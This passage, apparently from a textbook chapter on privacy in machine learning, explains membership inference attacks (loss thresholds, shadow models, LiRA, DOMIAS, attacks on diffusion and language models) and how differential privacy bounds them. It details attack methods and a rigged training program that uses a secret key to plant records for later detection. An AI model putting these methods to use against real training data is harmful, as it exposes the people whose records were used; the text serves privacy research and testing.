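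For a predictive model, the simplest signal is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction for a record gets worse. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. The hospital's model gave the 64-year-old smoker a 12% chance of lung cancer, which the patient does have, so the loss is 2.12. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker can answer "member" whenever the loss is below some threshold.

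Yeom and colleagues also analysed a cruder rule for models that return only a label, in which the attacker answers "member" if the label is correct. If a model correctly labels 97% of its training records and 85% of other records, this attacker's advantage is 0.12, the difference between the two rates.

A year earlier, Shokri and colleagues had introduced a more elaborate method that uses shadow models. The attacker trains several models of the same type as the target on similar data, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and with records it wasn't trained on, labels the outputs "in" and "out", and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. This classifier is then given the target model's output for the record being tested. An attacker with no similar data can make some by starting from a random record,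 changing a few fields at a time and keeping the changes that raise the target model's confidence.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median precision was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon's default settings, compared with 50% for guessing. On a Google model that predicted the main procedure in Texas hospital stays, the attack's precision was above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures. That model had overfitted badly, with 66% accuracy on its training records and only 51% on others.

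### The likelihood ratio attack

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, although some are much easier to predict than others. A model may have a low loss on a typical asthma patient whether or not it trained on that patient. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed how much this matters in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A loss threshold was 60% accurate when half the photographs were members. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest of membership, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attacker could confidently identify some non-members but almost no members.

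Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), asks how the model would treat this particular record in each case. The attacker trains, say, 256 shadow models on random halves of a pool of records, so that 128 of them trained on the target's record and 128 did not. Suppose the losses on that record follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 in the models that trained on it, and one with mean 2.0 in those that did not, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The real model's loss on the record is 1.1. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at 1.1 divided by the height of the second:

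$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(1.1-1.0)^2/(2\cdot 0.5^2)}}{e^{-(1.1-2.0)^2/(2\cdot 0.5^2)}} = \frac{e^{-0.02}}{e^{-1.62}} = e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$$

A loss of 1.1 is about five times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it did not. An attacker who started at even odds would raise the probability of membership to 83%, while one who started at 1 in 100 would raise it to only 4.8%.

The same loss can be strong evidence of membership for one person and almost none for another. For a very typical patient, the mean loss might be 1.0 when the record is in the training data and 1.1 when it isn't, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.98. For a very unusual patient, the means might be 1.0 and 3.0, giving a ratio of over 1,300.

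The attacker uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding it identifies the most members at any chosen false positive rate. The lemma strictly concerns the probability of the whole model, which nobody can compute, so LiRA uses the model's output on one record instead. Losses also aren't normally distributed, so Carlini and colleagues convert the probability $p$ that the model gives to the true label into $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is approximately normal.

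They compared the attacks on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

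LiRA is only modestly more accurate than earlier attacks, but it identifies far more members at a low false positive rate. Its main drawback is computing time, since the full attack requires training new models for each batch of targets. A faster variant uses only models that never trained on the target and checks whether the attacked model is unusually confident by comparison. It still found 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10.

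### Why average scores mislead

The difference matters because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might ask about. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of an epidemic in which the training set is the patients admitted to one hospital and the candidates are everyone else in the city. They replace the fair coin in the game with one that lands on "member" with probability $\pi$, and recommend reporting precision alongside advantage:

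$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The table compares a broad attack, which flags many people on weak evidence, with a narrow one, which flags very few. Its last three rows assume 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 are members.

| | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 0.01% |
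| Accuracy on an even split | 60% | 52.5% |
| Membership advantage | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Members flagged | 60 | 5 |
| Non-members flagged | 3,960 | 1 |
| Precision | 1.5% | 83% |

The broad attack is more accurate and has four times the advantage, but being flagged by it is only weak evidence of membership. The narrow attack misses 95 of the 100 members, but five of the six people it flags are members. Carlini and colleagues argue that a privacy test should look for attacks like the narrow one, because reliably exposing a few people is already a breach. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

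Advantage is an average over patients, so it can be close to zero even when one patient's full record is exposed. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a procedure that publishes the full record of one random patient out of 10,000. An attacker who answers "member" only for the published patient has an advantage of 0.0001, but that answer is always correct.

Precision at a low false positive rate also has problems. An attacker must choose the threshold without knowing which records are members, but most published evaluations choose it using the target model's scores on records whose membership is known. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, set the threshold from shadow models alone. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with good protection against overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average.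 Precision was about 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was, and it varied widely between target models. When they repeated the procedure with new random choices, it flagged quite different records. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable, which suggests that it is more reliable for a data owner than any single list of "vulnerable" people.

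### Why models leak

Overfitting is the obvious cause. The label-only attack of Yeom and colleagues gains as much advantage as the model has excess accuracy on its training records, so an overfitted classifier always leaks something. Jebreel and Sánchez show that the remedy can be cheap. They retrained their CIFAR-10 classifier with standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the photographs during training, and then started from a model that had already learned from a large public photograph collection:

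| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Average loss on new photographs, relative to training ones | Members LiRA found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 71 times | 10.3% |
| Measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 times | 2.7% |
| The same, after public pre-training | 97.0% | 1.4 times | 0.5% |

The first row also shows that a model can leak membership information even when its accuracy is similar on training and new data. The model classified 99.9% of its training photographs and 93.6% of new ones correctly, a small gap by the standards of the field. Its loss separated the two groups more clearly, because it was far more certain about the photographs it had trained on. Carlini and colleagues likewise found pairs of CIFAR-10 models with identical accuracy gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other.

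A model can also leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues prove this with a rigged training program that uses a secret key to derive a few made-up records from each real one and adds them to the training data. Someone with the key can derive the same made-up records for any person and check whether the model returns the made-up labels, which identifies members almost perfectly. For everyone else, the model behaves normally, and its average error barely changes. Image classifiers that the researchers trained this way still predicted new images well.

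Outliers can cause a milder version of the same effect in honest training. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual photographs to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how much the shadow models' results differed with and without each one. The difference was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, larger for photographs from a slightly different source, and much larger still for photographs with deliberately wrong labels. No general pattern would lead a model to a wrong label, so it can return that label only if it memorised the record.

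A model can generalise well on average and still reveal that particular records were in its training data. Suppose ten of the hospital's 10,000 patients are so unusual that the model gets their diagnoses right only because it trained on them, while its outputs for the other patients are the same as if it had not trained on their records. Training on those ten raises its accuracy on the training records by only 0.1 percentage points, but an attacker with good shadow models could still identify all ten without any false alarms.

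Training may not be able to remove all of this leakage. Carlini and colleagues cite work, starting with Feldman, which suggests that the most accurate models need some memorisation. If only one training record describes a rare kind of patient, a model that ignores it will do worse on the next patient of that kind. Carlini and colleagues also found that their more accurate CIFAR-10 models tended to be easier to attack. The most accurate model in the table above leaked least, but it got much of its accuracy from public photographs and so relied less on each private one. Only data owners who can find suitable public data have this option.

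### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy bounds the advantage of every possible attacker, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Fix any attack and treat "the attacker answers *member*" as one of the output sets in the definition. Swapping one record can change its probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the same goes for "the attacker answers *non-member*". This gives two inequalities:

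$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}, \qquad 1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

Add them, and write $A$ for the advantage, TPR − FPR:

$$1 + A \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - A), \quad\text{so}\quad A \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) proved this bound, with a small extra term for δ, in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. It improves on two earlier bounds. Yeom and colleagues' bound was $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, which exceeds 1 once ε passes 0.69 and so places no limit on the advantage. *That which we call private* (2019) gave $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which at ε = 1 allows an advantage of 0.63, compared with 0.46 under the newer bound.

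Differential privacy also limits precision. An attacker can raise the odds that a record is a member by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) uses this to show how the best possible precision depends on the share of members among the candidates.

| ε | Largest advantage | Largest accuracy, even split | Largest precision, 1 member in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
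| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 1, an attacker can do fairly well when half the candidate records come from the training data, but learn almost nothing about a given record when only one in a hundred does. At ε = 10, the guarantee offers no meaningful protection. A model with ε = 10 doesn't necessarily leak, but only testing can show whether it does. Humphries and colleagues note that known attacks have often fallen far short of the bound.

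The inequalities also give a lower bound on ε from an attack's measured rates. If an attack has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, ε must be at least ln(60/40), or 0.41. For the narrow attack, with rates of 5% and 0.01%, ε must be at least ln(500), or 6.2. So the attack with the lower accuracy is evidence of a much weaker guarantee, provided the researchers tested enough non-members to measure a false positive rate of one in 10,000.

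The bound depends on the records being independent draws from one population. Humphries and colleagues consider a city with several hospitals, where one hospital trains the model and the non-members come from the others. The other training records then also carry information about which hospital trained the model, so limiting the influence of one record no longer limits the attacker. This is the problem of the family with flu on a larger scale. In the worst case, where all $n$ records are identical, the factor is $e^{n\varepsilon}$.

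Even when the records are independent, the bound does not limit population inference, so a membership score near zero is not evidence that a model reveals little about people. In their survey of attacks, Dwork and colleagues call population inference "correlation detection" and do not count it as an attack.

### Influence and harm

The game measures how much one record influences a model. It does not measure the harm of revealing that the record was in the training data, which depends on the dataset, as the examples of the census and the smokers-only study showed.

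Testing for membership is useful even when membership itself is harmless. Yeom and colleagues prove that any attacker who guesses a hidden field of a record better for members than for non-members can be turned into a membership attacker, so ruling out all membership attacks would also rule out that kind of leak. An attacker can also recover whole training records by generating many candidates and using a membership test to pick out the real ones. A successful membership attack is therefore an early warning of these more damaging attacks, though it doesn't show that they would work.

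The score also leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. Suppose an employer uses the broad attack to check 10,000 job applicants against a model trained on a cancer registry. The attack flags 3,960 people who were never in the registry. In the game, each of them counts as a mistake by the attacker, but an employer who believes the result would turn them all away.

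## Membership inference against generative models

A membership attack on a predictive model usually starts by querying the model with a record and computing the loss. If a hospital releases only a synthetic table, the attacker has no model to query. The attacker then needs another score that is higher for records in the generator's training data, and the options depend on the type of generator and how much of it the hospital has released.

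### Discriminators and near neighbours

A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which makes artificial records, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these apart from the real training records by scoring how real each record looks. An overfitted discriminator gives its highest scores to the real records it trained on. LOGAN, an early attack on generative models, uses those scores as evidence of membership. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, point out that an owner can easily prevent this by leaving the discriminator out of the release. A second version of LOGAN does not need the discriminator. The attacker trains a new classifier to separate the synthetic records from real records collected elsewhere, and treats a target as a likely member if the classifier labels it synthetic.

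Other attacks use the synthetic rows closest to the target, because a generator that has memorised a record tends to produce near copies of it. The Monte Carlo attack computes the share of synthetic rows within a fixed distance of the target. GAN-Leaks uses the distance to the nearest synthetic row, and a shorter distance suggests membership.

Both scores are higher for people with common records. Suppose the hospital's synthetic table has 10,000 rows, of which 80 lie close to the record of a 37-year-old with asthma and six lie close to the record of the 92-year-old with sarcoidosis. The Monte Carlo scores are 0.8% and 0.06%, so the attacker would be surer that the asthma patient was in the training data. But asthma at 37 is common, and those 80 rows would probably be there even if this patient had been left out.

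DOMIAS, an attack from 2023, corrects for this with a reference set of real records from the same population. The attacker estimates how densely synthetic rows cluster around the target $x$, does the same for the reference records, and divides:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If 0.8% of the reference records lie close to the asthma patient's record and 0.01% lie close to the 92-year-old's, the asthma patient scores 1 and the 92-year-old scores 6, which reverses their order.

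The division also removes the effect of an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the synthetic density is 0.10 at a hospital stay of two days and 0.02 at 20 days. Switching to a logarithmic scale multiplies each density by the length of the stay, which gives 0.20 and 0.40, so a score based on synthetic density alone now ranks the longer stay higher. The ratio stays the same because both of its densities are multiplied by the same factor.

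The reference density serves the same purpose as the models trained without the target record in LiRA. It is a cruder substitute because it describes the population rather than what this generator would have produced without the record. If a generator produces too many asthma patients, the ratio rises for all asthma patients, whether or not they were in the training data. In a fair test, this adds noise to the scores but doesn't create false evidence of leakage.

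*Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) gets closer to a with-and-without comparison, still using only the released table and reference records. Gen-LRA, the paper's attack, adds the target to the reference set and measures whether the enlarged set better explains the synthetic rows near the target. In 1,525 runs covering 35 datasets and nine types of generator, it ranked first more than twice as often as any competing attack. But its median AUC over its 100 best runs was only 0.594, so an attacker with only the synthetic table and reference records usually gets weak evidence.

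Sometimes the evidence is weak because the attacker measures distance in the wrong way. Some newer generators are language models that write each row as a string of text. If one of them memorised a bank balance of 48213.77 but wrote the first digit as 1, the result would be 18213.77, which is 30,000 away from the original but differs by only one character. Attacks that compare rows as points in space miss such leaks. Ward's second attack, LevAtt, looks for repeated digit sequences instead, and it identified members almost perfectly on some of these generators.

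A similar problem arises when a person's data is spread over several tables. *Finding Connections* constructs a case in which the number of transactions per customer reveals membership. Attacks on single rows could do no better than guess, while an attack that compared each customer's whole set of linked rows reached an AUC of 0.999. The case is artificial, but the same attack also found leakage in current generators trained on real databases.

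### Shadow modelling on synthetic tables

An attacker who knows which generator the hospital ran, and can run it too, can test the effect of one patient's record directly:

1. Collect records from the same population and draw many datasets from them, each the size of the hospital's. In half of them, replace a random record with the target's.
2. Run the generator on every dataset to get a synthetic table for each.
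3. Reduce each table to a list of counts.
4. Train a classifier to predict from the counts whether the target's record was in the dataset.
5. Compute the same counts for the hospital's table and apply the classifier.

The counts in step 3 come from counting queries, each of which counts the synthetic rows that match the target on a chosen set of fields. For the 92-year-old, the attacker might count the rows with age 92, those with age 92 and postcode 4102, and those with postcode 4102 and sarcoidosis. A record with four fields gives 15 such queries. Houssiau and colleagues introduced this choice of features. It works well because a generator that overfitted to the record is likely to produce too many rows that share some of its values.

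The method is expensive. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, ran the generator 1,200 times per attack, using 10 to 50 times as many extra records as the generator trained on. Each attack covers one target, so its score describes one person's exposure and not an average over all members. They attacked both the most unusual record in the data, meaning the one furthest from its nearest neighbours, and a typical one. The table gives the AUC on Adult, a public dataset of census records, with 1,000 training rows:

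| Generator | Shadow modelling, most unusual record | Shadow modelling, typical record | DOMIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.784 |
| The same type with differential privacy, ε = 1,000 | 0.803 | 0.660 | 0.595 |
| The same type with differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.511 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| SynthPop (predicts each column from earlier ones) | 0.790 | 0.669 | 0.595 |
| CTGAN (adversarial network) | 0.592 | 0.542 | 0.510 |

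The Bayesian network leaks the most. It is the kind of generator that stored a 100% sarcoidosis rate for one patient. Even its typical record is exposed, probably because few of the 1,000 people share the same combination of 15 fields. SynthPop looks fairly safe under DOMIAS but much less safe when the target is unusual. The scores at ε = 10 are close to chance, far below what the formal guarantee allows.

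Scassola and colleagues, whose company also had a generator in the test, propose a check that takes less computation. They train the generator only twice, once on each of two datasets, and measure how well a classifier can tell which dataset a record came from. Across generators and datasets, the check's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the shadow attack on typical records, but only 0.17 with the attack on the most unusual ones. The check may be useful for comparing generators, but it cannot replace a direct test of the most exposed person.

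### Denoising error and the MIDST contest

Diffusion models have a loss of their own. In training, the developer takes a record $x_0$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, and has the network predict the noise from the result:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat\epsilon(x_t, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

The step $t$ sets the share of noise through $\bar\alpha_t$, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction. To generate data, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. An attacker with access to the network can add noise to a candidate record and measure the prediction error, which should be lower for members. This error depends heavily on the noise drawn, so some attacks reduce the randomness. SecMI follows a fixed sequence of denoising steps and measures the reconstruction error along the way. PIA perturbs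 the record with noise that the model predicted.

The *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* tested how well attacks on diffusion models work for tables. The organisers trained three kinds of generator on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. For 30 models of each kind, entrants also got the training data, so that they could develop their attacks. They then had to say which of a set of transactions the remaining models had trained on, with half of the answers being "member". The score was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so guessing would earn 10%. The contest drew more than 700 submissions from 71 participants, and one team, Tartan Federer, won all four tracks:

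| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, several linked tables | 35% | None clearly better than guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, several linked tables | 23% | 20% |

Tartan Federer's white-box attack started from SecMI, which works well on images but did poorly on tables. The team found that the choice of noise strongly affected the attack's performance, and trained a classifier on the losses from many noise samples and time steps. The black-box runner-up on the single-table track used a classifier that took as input DOMIAS scores, shadow-model outputs, and distances between the target and the synthetic rows.

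These scores show that releasing synthetic rows from a diffusion model does not by itself prevent leakage, but the winning attack is much less precise when few candidates are members. With a 46% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate, its precision is 82% if half the candidates are members and only 4.4% if one in a hundred is. The organisers also ranked entries on the single-table tracks by the better of two results, and most entrants attacked only TabDDPM, so the contest provides little evidence about whether its alternative, TabSyn, is safer.

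The lower scores for linked tables are odd, because an attacker could ignore the extra tables. According to *Finding Connections*, the winner did ignore them. The contest also scored single transactions, although the bank had about 190 per client. A "non-member" transaction could therefore belong to a client whose other transactions were in the training data. The scores don't measure how easily an attacker could detect that a client was in the data.

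### Image models

Plain denoising error does little against large image generators, which have learned to denoise unfamiliar pictures well. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, use the caption instead. They add noise to an image and have the model predict that noise twice, once with the image's own caption and once with a different one. Let $r$ be the error under the true caption and $\delta$ the change in the prediction when the caption changes. The score averages

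$$\frac{\langle r, \delta\rangle}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

over many captions and noises. A negative value means that moving towards the other caption's prediction would at first reduce the error. Training has already brought a member's prediction close to the best one for its own caption, so other captions offer less improvement and the score is higher.

They compared this attack, called LoFIT, with plain denoising error and with CLiD, an earlier attack that measures how much the true caption lowers the error:

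| Stable Diffusion model attacked | Plain error | CLiD (better of two versions) | LoFIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, fine-tuned on 10,000 photographs | 0.524 | 0.718 | 0.935 |
| SD-XL, fine-tuned on the same photographs | 0.514 | 0.880 | 0.978 |
| Version 1.5, original training data | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.602 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small collection. In these runs the model processed each photograph about 32 times, whereas an image in the original training data was one of a vast number from the web. For this reason, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* that tests on fine-tuned models overstate how well attacks would work on the original training data, which is the subject of most copyright disputes. A high score still matters to a clinic that fine-tunes a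 public model on its own patients' scans, because the test reproduces that situation.

LoFIT needs access to the network's noise predictions, which commercial image services don't provide. Qi and colleagues designed an attack that needs only prompts. They reword the caption of a suspect image many times, generate pictures from each version and keep those most similar to the suspect. If the model memorised the image, slightly different captions should still produce something close to it. Cha and colleagues also ran this attack on the original training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its AUC was 0.571, below LoFIT's, but at a 5% false positive rate it found 11.2% of members, compared with 10.1% for LoFIT. Both attacks did better than chance on this pre-training data, but their results are far too weak to show that the developer used a particular picture.

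### What more training data does

Each record usually has less influence on a model as the training set grows. Zhumagambetov and colleagues measured this by attacking four generators of intensive-care records, where each record contained 288 readings of nine vital signs and laboratory values. Every attack they ran, including the Monte Carlo attack, GAN-Leaks and DOMIAS, did no better than chance once the generator had trained on more than about 500 records. Some attacks worked on generators trained on fewer records, particularly the diffusion model. Reference records from other hospitals were about as useful to the attacker as records from the same hospital.

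The title of their paper also calls such models "privacy preserving", which is a stronger claim than the results support. As a check, they gave the attacks the real training records in place of synthetic ones. Some attacks still failed when there were more than 250 training records, so their failure on synthetic data is weak evidence about the generators. None of the attacks used shadow models or the generators' parameters. In the MIDST contest, black-box attackers with shadow models found 25% of members at a 10% false positive rate, even though the generators had trained on 20,000 records. The two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but 500 records is not a general safety threshold.

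### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a piece of text), so an attacker can measure the loss on any passage. Attacks that take little compute use this loss or a variation on it and need no reference models. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on five models from the open Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers shuffled the training text and published its order, so passages from before a chosen point in training could serve as members and later ones as non-members. All AUCs fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance.

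This left open whether the attacks were too weak or there was nothing to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2 to find out. They attacked each target with LiRA, using 128 reference models. Going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing would hardly have helped. They trained each model once through its data, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget:

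| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The models leaked some membership information, but not much. The researchers had expected roughly equal scores across model sizes, since the training data grew in step with the models, and they have no firm explanation for the uneven results. When they instead kept the training set at about 8.3 million documents, larger models leaked more.

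Repetition had a clearer effect. The 44-million-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half the data, which takes the same amount of computing. The smaller dataset explains little of this rise, because the AUC after the first of the two passes was only 0.628. But the second pass did not help the attacker at very low false positive rates, so it made the average member easier to detect without exposing many people with near certainty.

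In practice, no outsider could train 128 copies of a commercial model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, obtained one nearly perfect reference model. They used OLMo 2, an open language model with a billion parameters, which the Allen Institute for AI had published along with its training data and the order in which the model processed it. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pre-training and inserted new documents at set points. To choose these documents, they matched 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly picked one from each pair. The published model, which had not been trained on the inserted documents, served as the reference.

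For real documents that the model had processed only once, the AUC depended on what the attacker could compare with:

| Attacker's reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (best of several attacks) | 0.566 |
| Published model from before this stage of training | 0.603 |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
| The exact counterpart without the documents | 0.767 |

Even the last attacker, who could not exist in practice, identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Training on a document once raised its log-probability by 0.0221 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs. Evidence about groups of documents was much stronger, and comparing the average over 20 members with the average over 20 non-members raised the AUC to 0.990. A publisher with many articles may therefore be able to show that a developer trained on its archive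 without being able to prove it for any one article.

For scientific papers, the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. Each figure is based on only about a hundred pairs for the repeated papers, so the last two are rough. The pattern matches that of the fine-tuned image models and of the language models trained twice on their data.

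The same experiment measured how much the model learned about documents like the inserted ones. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted gained 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the additional 0.0232 that came from inserting a paper. This gain reflects population learning, in which the model used the inserted papers to get better at predicting scientific papers in general. Matching each member with a similar non-member removes this general gain from the average comparison.

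### Membership and extraction

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training data. Hayes and colleagues found that the passages most exposed to membership inference in their 140-million-parameter model were still hard to extract, although researchers have often treated the two as signs of the same memorisation. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. The researchers computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens of each passage, would produce the next 50 exactly. For the member that was easiest to extract, this probability was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

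Membership inference depends on how much training on a passage changed its probability, whereas extraction depends on how high that probability is. Suppose that, without training on a private letter, a model would continue it correctly once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The average gain that Banaei and colleagues found, 0.0221 per token, would make a 50-token continuation about three times as likely. That gives an attacker some evidence that the letter was in the training data, but the model would still produce the continuation only about three times in $10^{20}$ attempts, too rarely for extraction to be practical.

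Text can also be easy to extract without revealing anything about a particular record. A model will complete a famous prayer almost perfectly, and would do so even if any one web page containing it had been missing from the training data. By the with-and-without test, text counts as leakage from a record only if the model would not have produced it without that record. A successful extraction therefore needs a comparison with a model trained without the record, just as a successful guess about a patient's diagnosis does.

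Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between membership inference and extraction, but their test could hardly have found one. None of the correctly identified members was extractable in practice, so there were no successful extractions to compare with the membership scores. The result shows that membership inference can succeed where this kind of extraction fails, but the two may still be related in models that have processed the same text dozens of times, where both attacks should become easier.

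Whether an attack extracts training images also depends on its method. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on a few thousand faces or fewer and examined them at many points during training. The models' predictions began to pull nearby images towards individual training faces, but not towards held-out ones, before any copy appeared in the generated pictures. At one such point, only about 0.1% of newly generated faces were copies, so an owner who only generated a batch of pictures and looked for copies would have found almost none. But when the researchers took generated images and repeatedly added a little noise and removed it again, more than 30% had become copies of training faces after 500 rounds.

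## Membership tests that detect a different population

In the membership game, members and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker cannot win just by checking postcodes. Drawing the two groups from different periods can spoil a test in the same way. If the hospital trained a model on patients admitted up to 2019 and a researcher used patients from 2021 as the non-members, an attacker could score well without using the model by answering "non-member" for everyone with COVID-19.

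This problem became widespread in research on large language models. Many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot set aside a random part of it before training. From 2023, researchers instead built test sets after a model's release. They took members from sources that developers commonly use, such as Wikipedia, and non-members from the same sources after the model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training text. Attacks scored AUCs as high as 0.88 on these sets. But text written after the cutoff mentions people, products and events that the training data could not contain, so the model gives it lower probabilities. An attack based on loss can therefore succeed by telling old text from new.

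### Blind attacks

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested blind attacks, which used only the text of each item and no model. These attacks beat the best published attack on each of eight published test sets.

WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes members from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. One rule extracts every date in a passage and labels the passage a member if the latest date is before 2023. It found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best attack that queried a model found 43.2%. A classifier trained on the words in each passage found 94.7%. For full research papers, the rule uses the years in the citations, because a paper that cites nothing from 2022 or later is probably old, and so probably a member.

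Another rule looks for rare pieces of text. For each sequence of up to five words or characters, it compares the share of members that contain it with the share of non-members that do. It keeps the sequence with the highest ratio, repeats the search, and labels a new item as a member if it contains any of the kept sequences. This worked on LAION-MI, a test set of captioned images whose creators had tried hard to make the two groups alike. The members' captions were originally in English, while the non-members' captions were machine-translated. A special space character that the translation program never outputs appeared in 0.3% of members' captions and in none of the non-members'.

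| Test set | How non-members differ | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Written six or more years later | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Articles created after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers posted after the cutoff | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
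| arXiv, all earlier papers | Papers from the month after the cutoff | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one earlier month | Papers from the month after the cutoff | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Machine-translated captions | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added to the site later | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

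The Gutenberg result shows how hard it is to repair such a set. The set's creators included only books published between 1850 and 1910, so the prose in both groups was about the same age. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it puts at the front of each book, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with links ending in ".html".

Some of the blind attacks learned from labelled members and non-members, an advantage many of the published attacks lacked, so the table doesn't rank methods fairly. The published attacks may have detected some real membership, but these test sets cannot show whether they did, because the text alone separates the groups.

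### What happens with a random split

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the effect directly. They attacked Pythia models, whose training text, a public collection called the Pile, has an official test split. They first compared Wikipedia passages from the training and test parts, then replaced the non-members with articles from after August 2023. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUCs were:

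| Attack | Non-members from the test split | Non-members from later articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss compared with another model's | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Loss on the least likely tokens only | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss relative to the text's compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Loss compared with slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

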